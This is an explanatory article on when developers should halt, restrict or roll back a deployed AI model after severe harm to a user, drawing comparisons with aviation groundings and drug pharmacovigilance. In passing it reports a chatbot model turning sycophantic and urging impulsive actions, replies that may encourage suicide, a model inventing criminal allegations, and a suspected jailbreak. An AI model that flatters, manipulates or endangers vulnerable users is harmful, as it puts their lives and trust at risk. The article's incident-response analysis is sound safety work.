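# Whether to halt a deployed AI model after one severe harm to a user

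## What it means to halt a deployed AI model

Halting a deployed AI model means stopping it from answering its users, temporarily or permanently. The decision is hardest when someone has died after long conversations with a chatbot that hundreds of millions of other people are using, and the developer has to act that day. It can switch the model off, limit it, or leave it running while engineers work on a fix.

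Chatterjee (2026), in *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*, reported on Sophie Rottenberg, who died at 29 after confiding her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. Some bereaved families have gone to court, including Adam Raine's parents, who sued OpenAI in 2025. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

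ChatGPT and its competitors run on general-purpose models, so halting one over a single fault also ends many unrelated uses. The model that harmed a person in crisis also writes code, drafts letters and answers customers for businesses that have built it into their products. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a proposal for how AI developers should respond to incidents, warns that in some industries a shutdown could itself cause deaths.

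### What there is to switch off

"The model" can mean several things, and a company can halt each of them separately. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that turn an input into an output. The hosted service is the servers that run those weights and answer requests, including requests that other companies' software sends through an API (application programming interface). The product, such as the ChatGPT app, is built on that service. Finally, other companies resell access to the model or build their own products on it. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) gives the example of an insurer whose customer service chatbot runs on an OpenAI model. OpenAI is the developer, the insurer is the deployer, and the insurer's customers are the users.

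GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had different retirement dates depending on the product and provider. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but kept it in the API, and business and education customers could use it in their custom chatbots until 3 April. Microsoft, which sells the same models through its Azure cloud, set its own retirement dates. When a customer asked on Microsoft's support forum which date applied (Patel, 2026, *Are GPT-4o-mini and other models retiring from Azure Foundry as well*), the accepted answer gave 31 March for standard deployments and 1 October for several other types. OpenAI's retirement schedule, *Deprecations*, lists the May 2024 version of GPT-4o for removal from the API on 23 October.

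The first and last dates are more than eight months apart. This was a planned retirement, and OpenAI normally promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. But an emergency order to "turn off GPT-4o" would have had to cover every one of those channels, because removing the model only from ChatGPT would have left it available elsewhere.

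### Hosted models and downloadable weights

A developer that has prepared can switch off a hosted model in minutes, because every request passes through servers that it or a partner controls. Once those servers stop accepting requests, no one can use the model. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) also suggests a direct line to the cloud operator, so that the operator can shut down the hardware at the developer's request.

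Anthropic halted its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on Friday 12 June 2026, after the US government barred foreigners from using them. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company announced the shutdown late that day. The ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and The Decoder explained that complying meant cutting off every customer worldwide, though Anthropic's other models stayed available. *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) described the frustration that followed among businesses. The ban was imposed on national security grounds, so the case is no precedent for how to weigh a user's death, but it shows that a company can withdraw a leading model from everyone within a day.

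No one can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale of access that runs from fully closed models, through hosted apps and APIs, to "open-weight" models that anyone can copy and run on their own computers. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can remove an open-weight model's files, which deters casual users, but a determined person can find a copy that someone saved or reposted. The host of a closed model can fix it for everyone at once, but the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and hope that people install it. The same limits apply when a closed model's weights leak.

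In autumn 2025, Google removed its open-weight model Gemma from AI Studio, its web tool for developers, after the model invented criminal allegations against Marsha Blackburn, a US senator. Google kept Gemma available through the API, VentureBeat reported. In a letter her office published as *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire* (2025), Blackburn objected that developers had already put the same weights into hundreds of applications, and she told Google to shut its models down completely until it could control them. Blackburn was a party to the dispute, but she was right on the technical point, because the downloaded copies would have kept running even if Google had closed its own services.

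### From blocking one account to a full halt

In manufacturing, a stop-ship means that a company stops supplying a product until it has dealt with a known fault. For a hosted AI model, it means a full halt, in which the developer stops serving the model to all users, temporarily or permanently. For downloadable weights, a stop-ship can only prevent new downloads from the developer.

Holding a model back before launch is an easier decision because nobody depends on it yet. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

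Short of a full halt, a developer can impose a restriction, which removes some users, features or uses while the model keeps running. O'Brien, Ee and Williams sort the available measures into five groups, of which only the last is a shutdown:

- Limits on particular users. The developer blocks an account that it has caught in abuse, or does the reverse and serves only an approved list. Google took the approved-list approach at launch with Gemini 4 Argon, which it withheld from the general public, as AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported.
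- Limits on frequency, such as a cap on how many messages a person can send in an hour.
- Limits on capabilities or features. A filter can block dangerous replies, or the software can end a session after a set number of messages. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites Google's decision in February 2024 to pause Gemini's generation of images of people.
- Limits on uses. The developer forbids customers to build the model into high-stakes applications, for instance self-driving cars, and penalises those who do.
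- Shutdown, which ranges from taking the model off the market to deleting it. It can include a bar on return until independent reviewers approve.

A developer can combine these, for example by cutting off the general public while still serving emergency services on an approved list. O'Brien and colleagues recommend a low threshold for mild measures such as filtering and a high one for shutdown. They wrote mainly with pathogen design, cyberattacks and disinformation in mind, but some of their tools, most obviously forcing a session to end, are also relevant when a person has been talking to a chatbot for hours.

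Rollback, which replaces the current version with an earlier one, has no group of its own in their scheme. They treat it as a fallback for customers who would otherwise lose service. OpenAI used it in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic: it validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on a Friday and by Sunday had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback, which let everyone keep access but took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable.

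Rolling back to an older version helps only if that version lacks the fault. When that is unclear, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the developer consider withdrawing earlier versions too.

Companies have sometimes gone straight to shutdown. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days because it made things up. Neither was available long enough for other businesses to build much on it. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate more once a model is built into thousands of other products, as leading models now usually are.

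### Which harms are at issue

Severe user harm means death, serious injury or comparable lasting damage to a person, where use of the model is a suspected cause. Suspicion is enough here because on the first day a developer will often have a chat log and a grieving family but no settled account of the cause. Hoffmann uses a stricter rule, counting an event as AI harm only where there is a direct link between the system's behaviour and the damage, which is sensible for classifying past incidents.

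Misuse against other people is a different problem from harm to the user. Hoffmann defines misuse as harm that the user intends and the developer does not, such as a criminal's use of ChatGPT to write malicious software. Blocking the criminal's account at least removes that criminal. When the user is the victim, there may be no bad actor to block, and closing the account of someone who has died does not protect the next person in the same state of mind. Hoffmann also separates failures, in which a system makes an error or malfunctions, from "integration harm", in which a system works as intended in a setting that does not suit it. A user's death after conversations with a chatbot could involve either. A reply that encourages suicide is a failure, but warm, agreeable, always-available conversation is close to the product's intended use and may still be bad for a particular person.

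Company safety frameworks mostly address a different case, large-scale catastrophe. O'Brien and colleagues define catastrophic risk as widespread harm on the order of several million deaths. Anthropic's policy, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), promised procedures for dangerous new capabilities, security incidents involving the weights, and severe jailbreaks (techniques for getting round a model's safeguards). It allowed for restricted access in emergencies "that cannot otherwise be mitigated". The evaluation scored these incident procedures at 50%, partly because the company promised to write them but described no existing ones. The scenarios named in the policy do not include a user's death.

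OpenAI's account of the sycophancy episode supports the same conclusion. In May 2025, the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. The company also tested answers to questions about suicide and health, but it had no launch test for sycophancy. It has since committed to treating such behaviour as a reason to block a release.

### Faults that come as rates

A language model is stochastic, meaning it can give different outputs for the same input. It writes one piece of a word at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A small difference early in a reply can make the rest of it very different.

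Suppose that engineers send the same prompt 1,000 times and three of the replies are dangerous. The fault appears at random, in about 0.3% of replies to that prompt. If a million people send it, around 3,000 of them will get a dangerous reply. An engineer who tries the prompt once after a death will almost certainly see a safe answer, and even 100 tries would turn up nothing dangerous about 74% of the time (0.997 multiplied by itself 100 times). Failing to reproduce the dangerous reply is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe. For the same reason, a similar number of safe replies after a repair is weak evidence that the repair worked.

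Real conversations are more complicated than this, because each reply depends on everything that came before it and users write different things. The rate for a long, despairing conversation may be very different from the rate for a single question. Hoffmann makes the related point that the usual practice of finding and patching security flaws does not suit these models, because they are probabilistic.

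### Four questions for every industry

AI developers have no settled procedure for any of this. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, lists standard playbooks for when to revoke API access or roll back a model as work still to be done. Aviation, medicine and car regulators have made similar decisions for decades, and their practice can be compared with that of AI companies on four questions: what triggers a halt, who decides, on what evidence, and what must someone show before the product returns?

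The trigger for a halt might be a single death, a cluster of reports or a measured rate. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to set thresholds in advance. In one of their invented scenarios, access shuts off automatically for most users once more than 3% of replies are marked "unsatisfactory". That threshold would catch a model that has gone wrong for everyone, but not one that has gone badly wrong for a single person, who may well have liked the replies.

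They leave each company to decide how to divide the authority to halt a model, but they describe one example at length, the cord that any worker on Toyota's production line can pull to stop it. In June 2026 the decision to halt came from outside the company.

The main dispute in the June case was over evidence. The government acted on a suspected jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic disputed the claim and called the order a "misunderstanding", but complied. Waiting for proof would have left the models running. Acting on every suspicion also does harm, because false alarms take a useful service away from people and lead staff to ignore the next alarm.

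O'Brien and colleagues call for extensive testing before a halted model returns to service, ideally with outside auditors, and for an "extremely high bar" if the model has proved capable of catastrophic failure. They also advise developers to write exceptions into their service contracts, so that uptime guarantees do not pressure them to restore a dangerous model too early. They do not say how high the bar should be for a model implicated in one death.

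## How aviation regulators decide to ground a fleet

Aviation has a written test for deciding whether to act after a single accident. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft designs and oversees airlines, applies the test and can bar every aircraft of a type from flying. It grounded one type of cargo plane four days after a crash in November 2025, before anyone knew the cause. In 2018 it let the Boeing 737 MAX keep flying after a crash that killed 189 people, and a second crash followed less than five months later.

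### The legal test

The FAA acts through airworthiness directives, which are legally binding orders to inspect, repair or stop flying an aircraft type. Under Part 39 of the federal aviation rules, reproduced in the eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives* (2002), the agency issues a directive when it finds that:

- the product has an unsafe condition; and
- that condition is "likely to exist or develop" in others built to the same type design.

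A type design is the approved set of drawings and specifications that all aircraft of a model share. The second finding therefore separates a fault in the model from a fault in one aircraft, such as a botched repair. The rule sets no minimum number of deaths and does not require a known cause. Many directives issued under it give airlines months to inspect a part, while a few ban flight until the work is done.

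Each flight that breaches a directive is a separate violation of the law. Owners can propose another way to deal with the fault, but the FAA must approve it before they use it.

A hosted AI model would meet the second condition almost automatically, because all of its users are served by the same weights. After a user's death, the argument would be about the first condition, which is whether the model was unsafe at all.

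The FAA normally publishes a proposed directive and takes public comments before making it final. In an emergency it can skip that step, because the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US agencies make rules, lets an agency act without prior comment for "good cause", such as when waiting would be against the public interest. The FAA then sends the order directly to the aircraft's owners, and it binds each of them on receipt. Airlines and others can comment after the order is published, and the FAA can amend it in response, but the aircraft stay grounded in the meantime.

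### The MD-11 grounding

On 4 November 2025, UPS Flight 2976, an MD-11 freighter, was taking off from Louisville, Kentucky, when its left engine came off, along with the pylon that held it to the wing. The plane rose about 30 feet and hit buildings beyond the runway. Three crew members and 12 people on the ground died, one of them 51 days later, according to *Opening Remarks at the NTSB Investigative Hearing on UPS Flight 2976* (Homendy, 2026). Homendy chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates air accidents.

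On Friday 7 November, before the regulator acted, Boeing advised the three airlines flying the MD-11 to suspend flights while it did more engineering analysis. Boeing had taken over the MD-11 when it bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997. UPS and FedEx grounded their MD-11s that day. According to FreightWaves' *UPS and FedEx halt MD-11 flying to conduct safety review*, the MD-11 made up about 9% of UPS's fleet and of FedEx's main fleet, and both companies had plans to cover the lost capacity. Air Cargo News reported that only 57 MD-11s were flying worldwide, with another 51 in storage. Grounding them was expensive for a few companies but barely noticeable to most of the public.

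The FAA made the grounding compulsory on 8 November. Its order, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025), banned further flight of 109 US-registered aircraft until owners had inspected and repaired each one by a method the agency approved. The order stated that the cause was still under investigation and that the FAA had no definitive data on what the inspections and repairs would cost. Owners can often get permission to fly a grounded plane to a repair shop, but this order ruled that out unless the FAA specifically agreed.

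The FAA grounded the MD-11s without waiting to find out whether the problem was confined to the plane that crashed. A maintenance error on that plane was a plausible cause, and would have meant the other MD-11s were safe. FLYING's *NTSB Focuses on Maintenance Procedures on First Day of UPS Crash Hearing* reports that the plane had come out of a maintenance overhaul on 18 October, less than three weeks before the crash. The only earlier crash in which a similar model had lost an engine, decades before, was attributed to improper maintenance.

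Six days later, the FAA issued a replacement order, also titled *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025). It added the MD-10 and the DC-10, older relatives of the MD-11, because their engine pylons had a similar design. This raised the number of US aircraft covered to 167.

The evidence came after both orders. On 20 November, the NTSB's preliminary report described fatigue cracks, which grow under repeated stress, in the lugs (metal loops) that attached the pylon to the wing (AIN, 2025). In January, the agency's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* described fatigue cracking around the whole circumference of a bearing inside that mount. The bearing's outer ring had split in two.

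Inspectors also found rings that had moved out of place on three other UPS MD-11s and one DC-10, according to AVweb's *NTSB: Tuesday Focuses On MD-11 Pylon Bearing Reports*. The FAA had added the DC-10 only because its design was similar to the MD-11's.

### Ten earlier failures

Louisville was the first fatal crash from this fault, but the part had failed before. Boeing and UPS knew by 2008 that the bearings could fracture and shift, according to testimony reported by FLYING. In a February 2011 service letter, which airlines do not have to follow, Boeing told airlines about four failures on three aircraft. Boeing had concluded that a failed bearing would not endanger a flight. It recommended a redesigned bearing for replacements but still allowed airlines to install the old one.

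Boeing later persuaded the FAA to extend the interval between major inspections from 19,900 flights to 29,260, so that airlines could combine maintenance jobs. Funk (2026), in *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed before engine flew*, reported that Boeing asked for this after learning of seven flawed bearings. Three more came to light before the crash. The plane that crashed had made 21,043 flights, so it would already have been due for inspection under the old schedule.

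The NTSB counted nine airline reports covering ten fractured bearings. Boeing had put only two of those reports through its formal safety review. Airlines had also entered part names and codes inconsistently, which made it harder to see a trend in the records.

At the NTSB's hearing in May 2026, officials from Boeing and the FAA acknowledged that they had not realised a broken bearing could lead to broken lugs. UPS blamed Boeing's assurance for its decision not to require the more detailed inspections. UPS has an interest in that account, and Jeff Guzzetti, a former crash investigator for the NTSB and the FAA, told Funk that Boeing, UPS, the FAA and the maintenance contractor had all played a part.

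Warning signs can precede the first fatal accident. The FAA grounded the MD-11 quickly after the first deaths, but it could have acted years earlier on the broken parts. An AI developer might have similar warning signs in its records, such as conversations in which the model encouraged a suicidal user who survived.

### How the MD-11 came back

FedEx made a test flight on 9 May 2026 and carried freight again the next day, six months after the grounding. The FAA told Kulisch, in *FAA clears grounded MD-11s for return to service*, that it had approved Boeing's plan for returning the MD-11 to service "after extensive review". Airlines had to replace the bearing before a plane could fly. According to Funk, they must now replace it again after every 4,000 flights, a far shorter interval than the old schedule set for inspections.

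The fleet returned to service one aircraft at a time. FedEx planned to remove the pylons wherever its planes were parked, ship them to Memphis or Indianapolis for the new bearings, and give its pilots refresher training. Western Global, the smallest of the three operators, returned its first MD-11 to service on 23 May, according to Air Data News. UPS retired its MD-11s instead.

The FAA accepted a repair for the known failure without waiting for the NTSB's official finding on the cause of the crash. In July, the NTSB's final report was still expected in late 2026 or early 2027.

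In a letter published on 24 April (Office of Representative McGarvey, 2026), Kentucky congressman Morgan McGarvey urged the FAA to ground the MD-11 permanently. He cited at least ten accidents that had destroyed aircraft since 1990, and a higher rate of such losses than any other wide-body airliner still flying in the United States. He also complained of instability on landing, which a new bearing does not fix. The FAA's order dealt with one unsafe condition and ended when the agency was satisfied with the remedy. It did not address whether the MD-11 was too dangerous to fly overall, but McGarvey noted that the agency could also suspend or revoke approval of a design.

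### The 737 MAX, which kept flying

In the 737 MAX case, the FAA knew more about the cause but did less. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Flight data soon pointed to MCAS, software on every 737 MAX that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so one faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly.

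On 7 November 2018, the FAA issued an emergency directive ordering airlines to add instructions to the flight manual for recognising the problem and switching off the system that was moving the nose. It did not ground the aircraft, which kept carrying passengers as Boeing began to rewrite the software.

To decide how urgently a fault needs fixing, the FAA uses its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). In its simplest form, engineers estimate the number of future fatal accidents by multiplying:

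- the number of aircraft affected, the hours each flies in a year and the years of service they have left;
- the rate at which the fault occurs per flight hour; and
- the chance that the fault, once it occurs, ends in a fatal accident.

They also estimate the risk to one person on one flight, and the risk across the fleet while airlines wait for a repair. Agency officials compare the results with guideline values and choose a deadline.

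The FAA's analysis of the 737 MAX was dated 3 December 2018, five weeks after the Lion Air crash. It estimated that, without a fix, the fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime, or roughly one every two or three years. The House Transportation Committee made the figure public at a hearing a year later.

The FAA agreed that the software had to change, but judged that the aircraft could fly in the meantime. The estimate of fifteen crashes was alarming, but it was for a future fleet of some 4,800 aircraft over decades, and airlines had fewer than 400 at the time. For a fleet that small, the same calculation gives low odds of another crash during the few months a repair was supposed to take. The FAA was also counting on pilots to follow the new instructions.

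Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019 after MCAS again pushed the nose down, killing 157 people. China grounded the 737 MAX the next day, and the European Union did so on 12 March. The FAA said the same day that it had no basis for a grounding, but it grounded the aircraft on 13 March after satellite tracking and wreckage from the site linked the two crashes.

Two of TARAM's inputs were very uncertain, which limited how reliable its result could be. One was how often the sensor would fail, which engineers had to estimate from a short service history. The other was how pilots would respond to a confusing emergency close to the ground. The interim measure left the fault in place and relied on the crew to deal with it. A developer that responds to a death by adding a warning to its chatbot takes a similar risk, but it relies on a user who may be in crisis and has had no training.

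The FAA lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020, after 20 months. Before the aircraft could carry passengers again, airlines had to:

- install new software that compares two sensors, activates only once per event and cannot overpower the pilots;
- separate some of the wiring that controls the tail;
- test the sensors and make a flight without passengers in each aircraft; and
- train their pilots in a simulator.

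The first requirement removed the single point of failure, and the last addressed the FAA's earlier assumption about pilots. The requirements were much more demanding than the 2018 manual change, partly because the FAA no longer trusted an argument that had failed before.

### A door plug and a software update

Regulators have also grounded aircraft when nobody had died. On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 in flight and the cabin lost pressure. The next day, the FAA grounded 171 aircraft with the same type of plug. The inspection was simple because mechanics could look directly at the plug and its fittings, and it took an estimated four to eight hours per plane. The agency approved final inspection instructions on 24 January, and airlines began flying the planes again two days later.

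NTSB investigators concluded that Boeing had delivered the Alaska aircraft without the four bolts meant to hold the plug in place. The error was in manufacturing, not in the approved drawings, but the same factory could have made it on other planes. The FAA also acted against the factory by barring Boeing from increasing 737 MAX production.

The European case most closely resembles a software company's problem. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down without a command from its pilots, and some passengers needed hospital treatment. Airbus traced the likely cause to a flight-control computer in which intense solar radiation could corrupt data. On 28 November it announced that around 6,000 aircraft, more than half of the A320 family in service, needed work. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued an emergency directive the same day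 requiring the work before further passenger flights.

Most of the aircraft needed a software rollback, which took a few hours, and airlines did much of the work overnight. Some older planes needed new hardware and waited longer. By 1 December, Airbus reported that fewer than 100 aircraft were left to fix.

The affected A320s outnumbered the MD-11s in service by about a hundred to one, and passengers had few substitutes for them, yet regulators still required the repair immediately. This was bearable because an earlier version without the fault was available. The aircraft also kept flying for a month between the incident and the order while Airbus worked out what had happened.

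### A crash that did not ground the type

Air India Flight 171, a Boeing 787-8 bound for London, crashed seconds after leaving Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025. It killed 241 people on board and 19 on the ground, more than any other accident described here. India's regulator ordered extra checks on Air India's 787s, but no authority grounded the type.

In the first days, investigators did not know the cause of either the Louisville or the Ahmedabad crash. At Louisville, though, they could see that a major part of the aircraft had fallen off, so something structural had plainly failed. The Ahmedabad plane, a 787, had lost thrust, which has many possible causes, and airlines had flown that model since 2011 without a fatal crash.

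The preliminary report in July 2025 made a defect shared across the fleet seem less likely, though it did not rule one out. Seconds after take-off, both engines' fuel switches had moved from "run" to "cutoff". Investigators have not publicly established why. A year later, checks involving the switch's manufacturer had found no abnormality, though technical work was continuing (Mehta, 2026, *Air India AI-171 Crash*). On 18 November 2026 the Indian government told the Supreme Court that the investigation was in its final stages (Mohanty, 2026, *'Ahmedabad Air India crash probe in final stages': Centre tells SC*).

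At first, many deaths after chatbot use are likely to look more like the Ahmedabad crash than the Louisville one. The model may have contributed, but there will be other explanations, and the death alone will not show which is right.

### Why regulators stopped some fleets and not others

| Aircraft | Deaths in the first event | Time from first event to grounding | Remedy | Time until flights resumed |
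|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD-11 | 15 | 4 days | New bearing | 6 months |
| 737 MAX | 189 | 4½ months, after a second crash | New software, wiring work and training | 20 months |
| 737-9 | 0 | 1 day | Inspection of the door plug | 3 weeks |
| A320 family | 0 | 29 days | Earlier software or new hardware | Hours to days for most |
| 787 | 260 | No grounding | None identified | Not applicable |

Whether other aircraft plausibly shared the cause explains more of these decisions than the number of deaths does. A missing engine, a missing door plug and a corrupted flight computer each gave regulators a specific reason to suspect that other aircraft had the same problem. They had no such reason after the Ahmedabad crash. The evidence can fall well short of proof, since the FAA grounded the MD-11 before it could explain how the engine came off.

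The 737 MAX is the exception, because the FAA let it keep flying even though a shared cause was evident within days. The time needed for a repair probably influenced that decision. Inspecting a door plug takes hours, so a regulator can order it without ending the service. Rewriting and certifying flight-control software takes many months, and a grounding would have lasted just as long. A slow repair makes a temporary measure attractive, but it also leaves people exposed to the fault for longer. The FAA accepted a long stoppage for the MD-11, but there were few of those aircraft and the airlines had others to use.

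An AI developer that can roll back to a safe earlier version is in Airbus's position. Without one, it faces the 737 MAX choice between a long outage and a temporary safeguard that may not work.

### Investigators independent of the manufacturer

The NTSB determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, but it cannot ground aircraft. The FAA can, but it also approved the design and the maintenance schedule, so an investigation may expose the FAA's own mistakes, as the MD-11 hearing did.

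An independent investigation can include the manufacturer. Boeing, UPS, the FAA, the maintenance contractor and the Teamsters union took part in the hearing as official parties because investigators needed their technical knowledge. They could question witnesses, who testified under oath, for five minutes at a time. Homendy, as chair, had the final say on disputes and did not allow questions about fault or legal liability. Investigators in other countries work in a similar way under Annex 13, part of the international rules on civil aviation. It gives the countries where the aircraft was designed, built, registered and operated a right to take part. In an affidavit quoted in The Pioneer's *Draft final probe report in Ahmedabad plane crash to be ready* (2026), India's investigators described the sole aim of Annex 13 as preventing future accidents.

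Not everyone trusts the Air India investigation, despite those rules. The captain's father and a safety group have asked India's Supreme Court for an independent inquiry under its supervision. They argue that nobody can trust the findings without independent access to the cockpit voice recording. The investigators reply that the law absolutely forbids them to disclose it to the public or to an outside committee. This confidentiality protects crews and witnesses, but it also prevents outsiders from checking a finding that could clear the aircraft and blame a pilot.

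An AI developer that investigates a death using its own chat logs has less independence than either system provides. Its position is closer to Boeing's in 2011, when the company reviewed failures of its own part and decided they were not dangerous. That judgement went largely unchallenged for 14 years, until the engine came off at Louisville.

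## How drug regulators decide to suspend a medicine

Nearly every effective medicine harms some of the people who take it. Regulators approve a medicine when they expect its benefits to outweigh its harms, so a death does not by itself end sales. After a death, the regulator judges whether it is evidence of a new risk, or of a larger risk than expected, and whether the benefits still outweigh the harms. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes this judgment.

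A medicine can return to the market with the same danger it had when it was removed, as all three products described below did. Aviation regulators, by contrast, make airlines repair an unsafe condition before an aircraft flies again.

Some dangers emerge only after approval because trials are small. A trial of 3,000 people will probably include no cases of a reaction that affects one user in 10,000. Companies and regulators therefore keep monitoring medicines for harm once they are on the market, which is called pharmacovigilance. The FDA says this monitoring is meant to find rare, latent or long-term effects that earlier testing missed.

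### From a report to a decision

Suppose that a patient dies of liver failure three weeks after starting a new tablet, and the patient's doctor suspects the tablet and tells the manufacturer. The case then goes through five steps:

1. The company records it. A valid report needs an identifiable patient, a reporter, a suspected medicine and a reaction.
2. The company sends the report to the FDA.
3. Assessors judge how likely it is that the tablet caused this patient's reaction.
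4. Analysts search for similar reports. If the evidence is strong enough to call for investigation, they have a signal, which is still short of proof.
5. The regulator weighs the risk against the benefits and chooses a measure.

In the second step, the federal rule in the eCFR requires a company to report any reaction, anywhere in the world, that is both serious and unexpected within 15 calendar days of first hearing about it. "Serious" includes death, a threat to life, a hospital stay and lasting disability. "Unexpected" means that the official prescribing information does not list the reaction. The company must report even if it doubts that its product caused the reaction. It must also investigate promptly and keep written procedures for all of this. *Introduction to Drug Law and Regulation* (2022), a course from the Food and Drug Law Institute, adds that the duty extends to cases that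 turn up in later studies, journals and unpublished papers.

At the fifth step, the regulator has four main measures:

- A warning adds the risk to the prescribing information. The most prominent American form is the boxed warning.
- A restriction limits who may receive the medicine, or who may supply it.
- A suspension stops supply while investigators learn more.
- A withdrawal takes the medicine off the market for good.

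Even the mildest of these can do harm, as when British women stopped taking their contraceptive pills after an official warning in 1995.

### Judging whether the medicine caused the reaction

Assessors often sort cases with the WHO-UMC scale, from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden. Its categories are certain, probable, possible and unlikely, plus two for reports that lack the information to decide. An expert reads the whole case and picks a category.

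*Adverse Reaction Reporting* (2013), from New Zealand's medicines regulator, Medsafe, lists strict conditions for rating a medicine's link to an event as "certain". The timing must be plausible, no other illness or medicine can explain the event, and it must be either a recognisable effect of the drug or a clearly identifiable clinical event. The patient must also have improved after stopping the medicine and, if restarting it was appropriate, had the same reaction again.

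Assessors call these last two tests dechallenge and rechallenge. They are powerful because each patient serves as their own comparison. If a rash fades when the tablets stop and returns when they restart, coincidence is an unlikely explanation. But nobody can run either test on a patient who has died, and doctors will rarely restart a drug that nearly killed someone, so the worst cases are often the hardest to classify as certain.

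The Naranjo scale, published in 1981, replaces the expert's overall impression with ten questions whose answers add up to a score from −4 to 13. A score of 9 or more means the drug is a definite cause of the reaction, 5 to 8 a probable cause, 1 to 4 a possible cause, and 0 or less a doubtful one.

The patient with liver failure would score 2 points because the reaction came after the tablet, and 1 because blood tests confirmed it. If doctors ruled out other likely causes, such as viral hepatitis, the case would gain 2 more points and be rated "probable", with a total of 5. If another cause could explain the illness, it would lose 1 point and be rated only "possible", with a total of 2. The questions about stopping and restarting the drug add nothing because the patient died, so the rating depends mostly on how thoroughly the doctors looked for other causes.

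Researchers have devised at least 34 methods for judging whether a drug caused a patient's harm, but they haven't agreed on which is best, and a single case seldom establishes the cause. Whether any of these methods can be adapted to chatbot transcripts is a separate question.

### Finding a pattern among the reports

Analysts can compare reports about one medicine with reports about all the others. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio, which shows whether a reaction makes up an unusually large share of a medicine's reports. With invented figures for the new tablet:

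| | Reports of liver failure | Reports of other reactions | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tablet | 20 | 480 | 500 |
| All other medicines | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Liver failure accounts for 20 of the tablet's 500 reports, or 4%. For all other medicines, it accounts for 1,000 of 100,000 reports, or 1%, so the ratio is 4. A widely used screening rule flags a medicine when there are at least three reports, the ratio is at least 2, and a chi-squared test gives a value of at least 4, which suggests that chance is an unlikely explanation. The tablet meets all three conditions.

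A ratio of 4 does not mean that the tablet quadruples the risk of liver failure, because the calculation doesn't account for how many patients took it. The 20 reports could have come from 10,000 patients or 10 million. News coverage can push the ratio up by prompting doctors to report. The kind of patient who takes the medicine can also raise it, since a drug for liver disease will attract reports of liver failure even if it is harmless. The same problem applies to chatbots if people already in distress are more likely to confide in them. The *PV Glossary* from Qinecsa, a company that sells pharmacovigilance software, presents such comparisons as a way to generate hypotheses, which experts then follow up by reading the individual cases.

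The main weakness of the system is that most reactions are never reported. In a 2006 review of 37 studies, Hazell and Shakir found that a median of 94% of reactions went unreported. At that rate, each report represents about 17 cases, but the rate varies too much between drugs, reactions and countries to estimate the true number by multiplying reports by 17. The proportional reporting ratio still works if doctors underreport all reactions equally, but they are more likely to report a reaction that is dramatic or that they already associate with the drug.

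Deaths after chatbot use may be even easier to miss. A doctor usually knows what a patient has been prescribed, but relatives may not know that someone had been talking to a chatbot.

### Six blood clots in 6.8 million doses

When analysts know how many people have used a product, they can estimate how many cases would have happened anyway. American officials did this in April 2021 for Johnson & Johnson's single-dose Janssen COVID-19 vaccine. Six vaccinated women aged 18 to 48 had developed clots in the veins that drain the brain and low levels of platelets, the blood cells that help clots form. One had died.

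Shimabukuro (2021), in *Reports of cerebral venous sinus thrombosis with thrombocytopenia after Janssen COVID-19 vaccine*, compared the number of clots reported after vaccination with the number expected without it, for advisers to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Women aged 20 to 50 had received 1,402,712 doses. Counting each woman as at risk for half of a 41-day period, or 5.6% of a year, gives about 79,000 years of exposure. Such clots normally affect between 0.5 and 2 people per 100,000 each year, so officials would have expected between 0.39 and 1.58 cases if the vaccine had no effect. There were six, or 3.8 to 15.2 times as many.

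Healio's *CDC advisory group says it needs more info on J&J vaccine* (2021) reported that Shimabukuro called the analysis "relatively crude". The result depended heavily on which group was analysed. Across all 6.86 million doses, the same arithmetic gives between 1.9 and 7.7 expected cases, so six would not stand out. The excess appeared when officials looked at younger women, but they chose that group after learning who the patients were, which tends to exaggerate a result.

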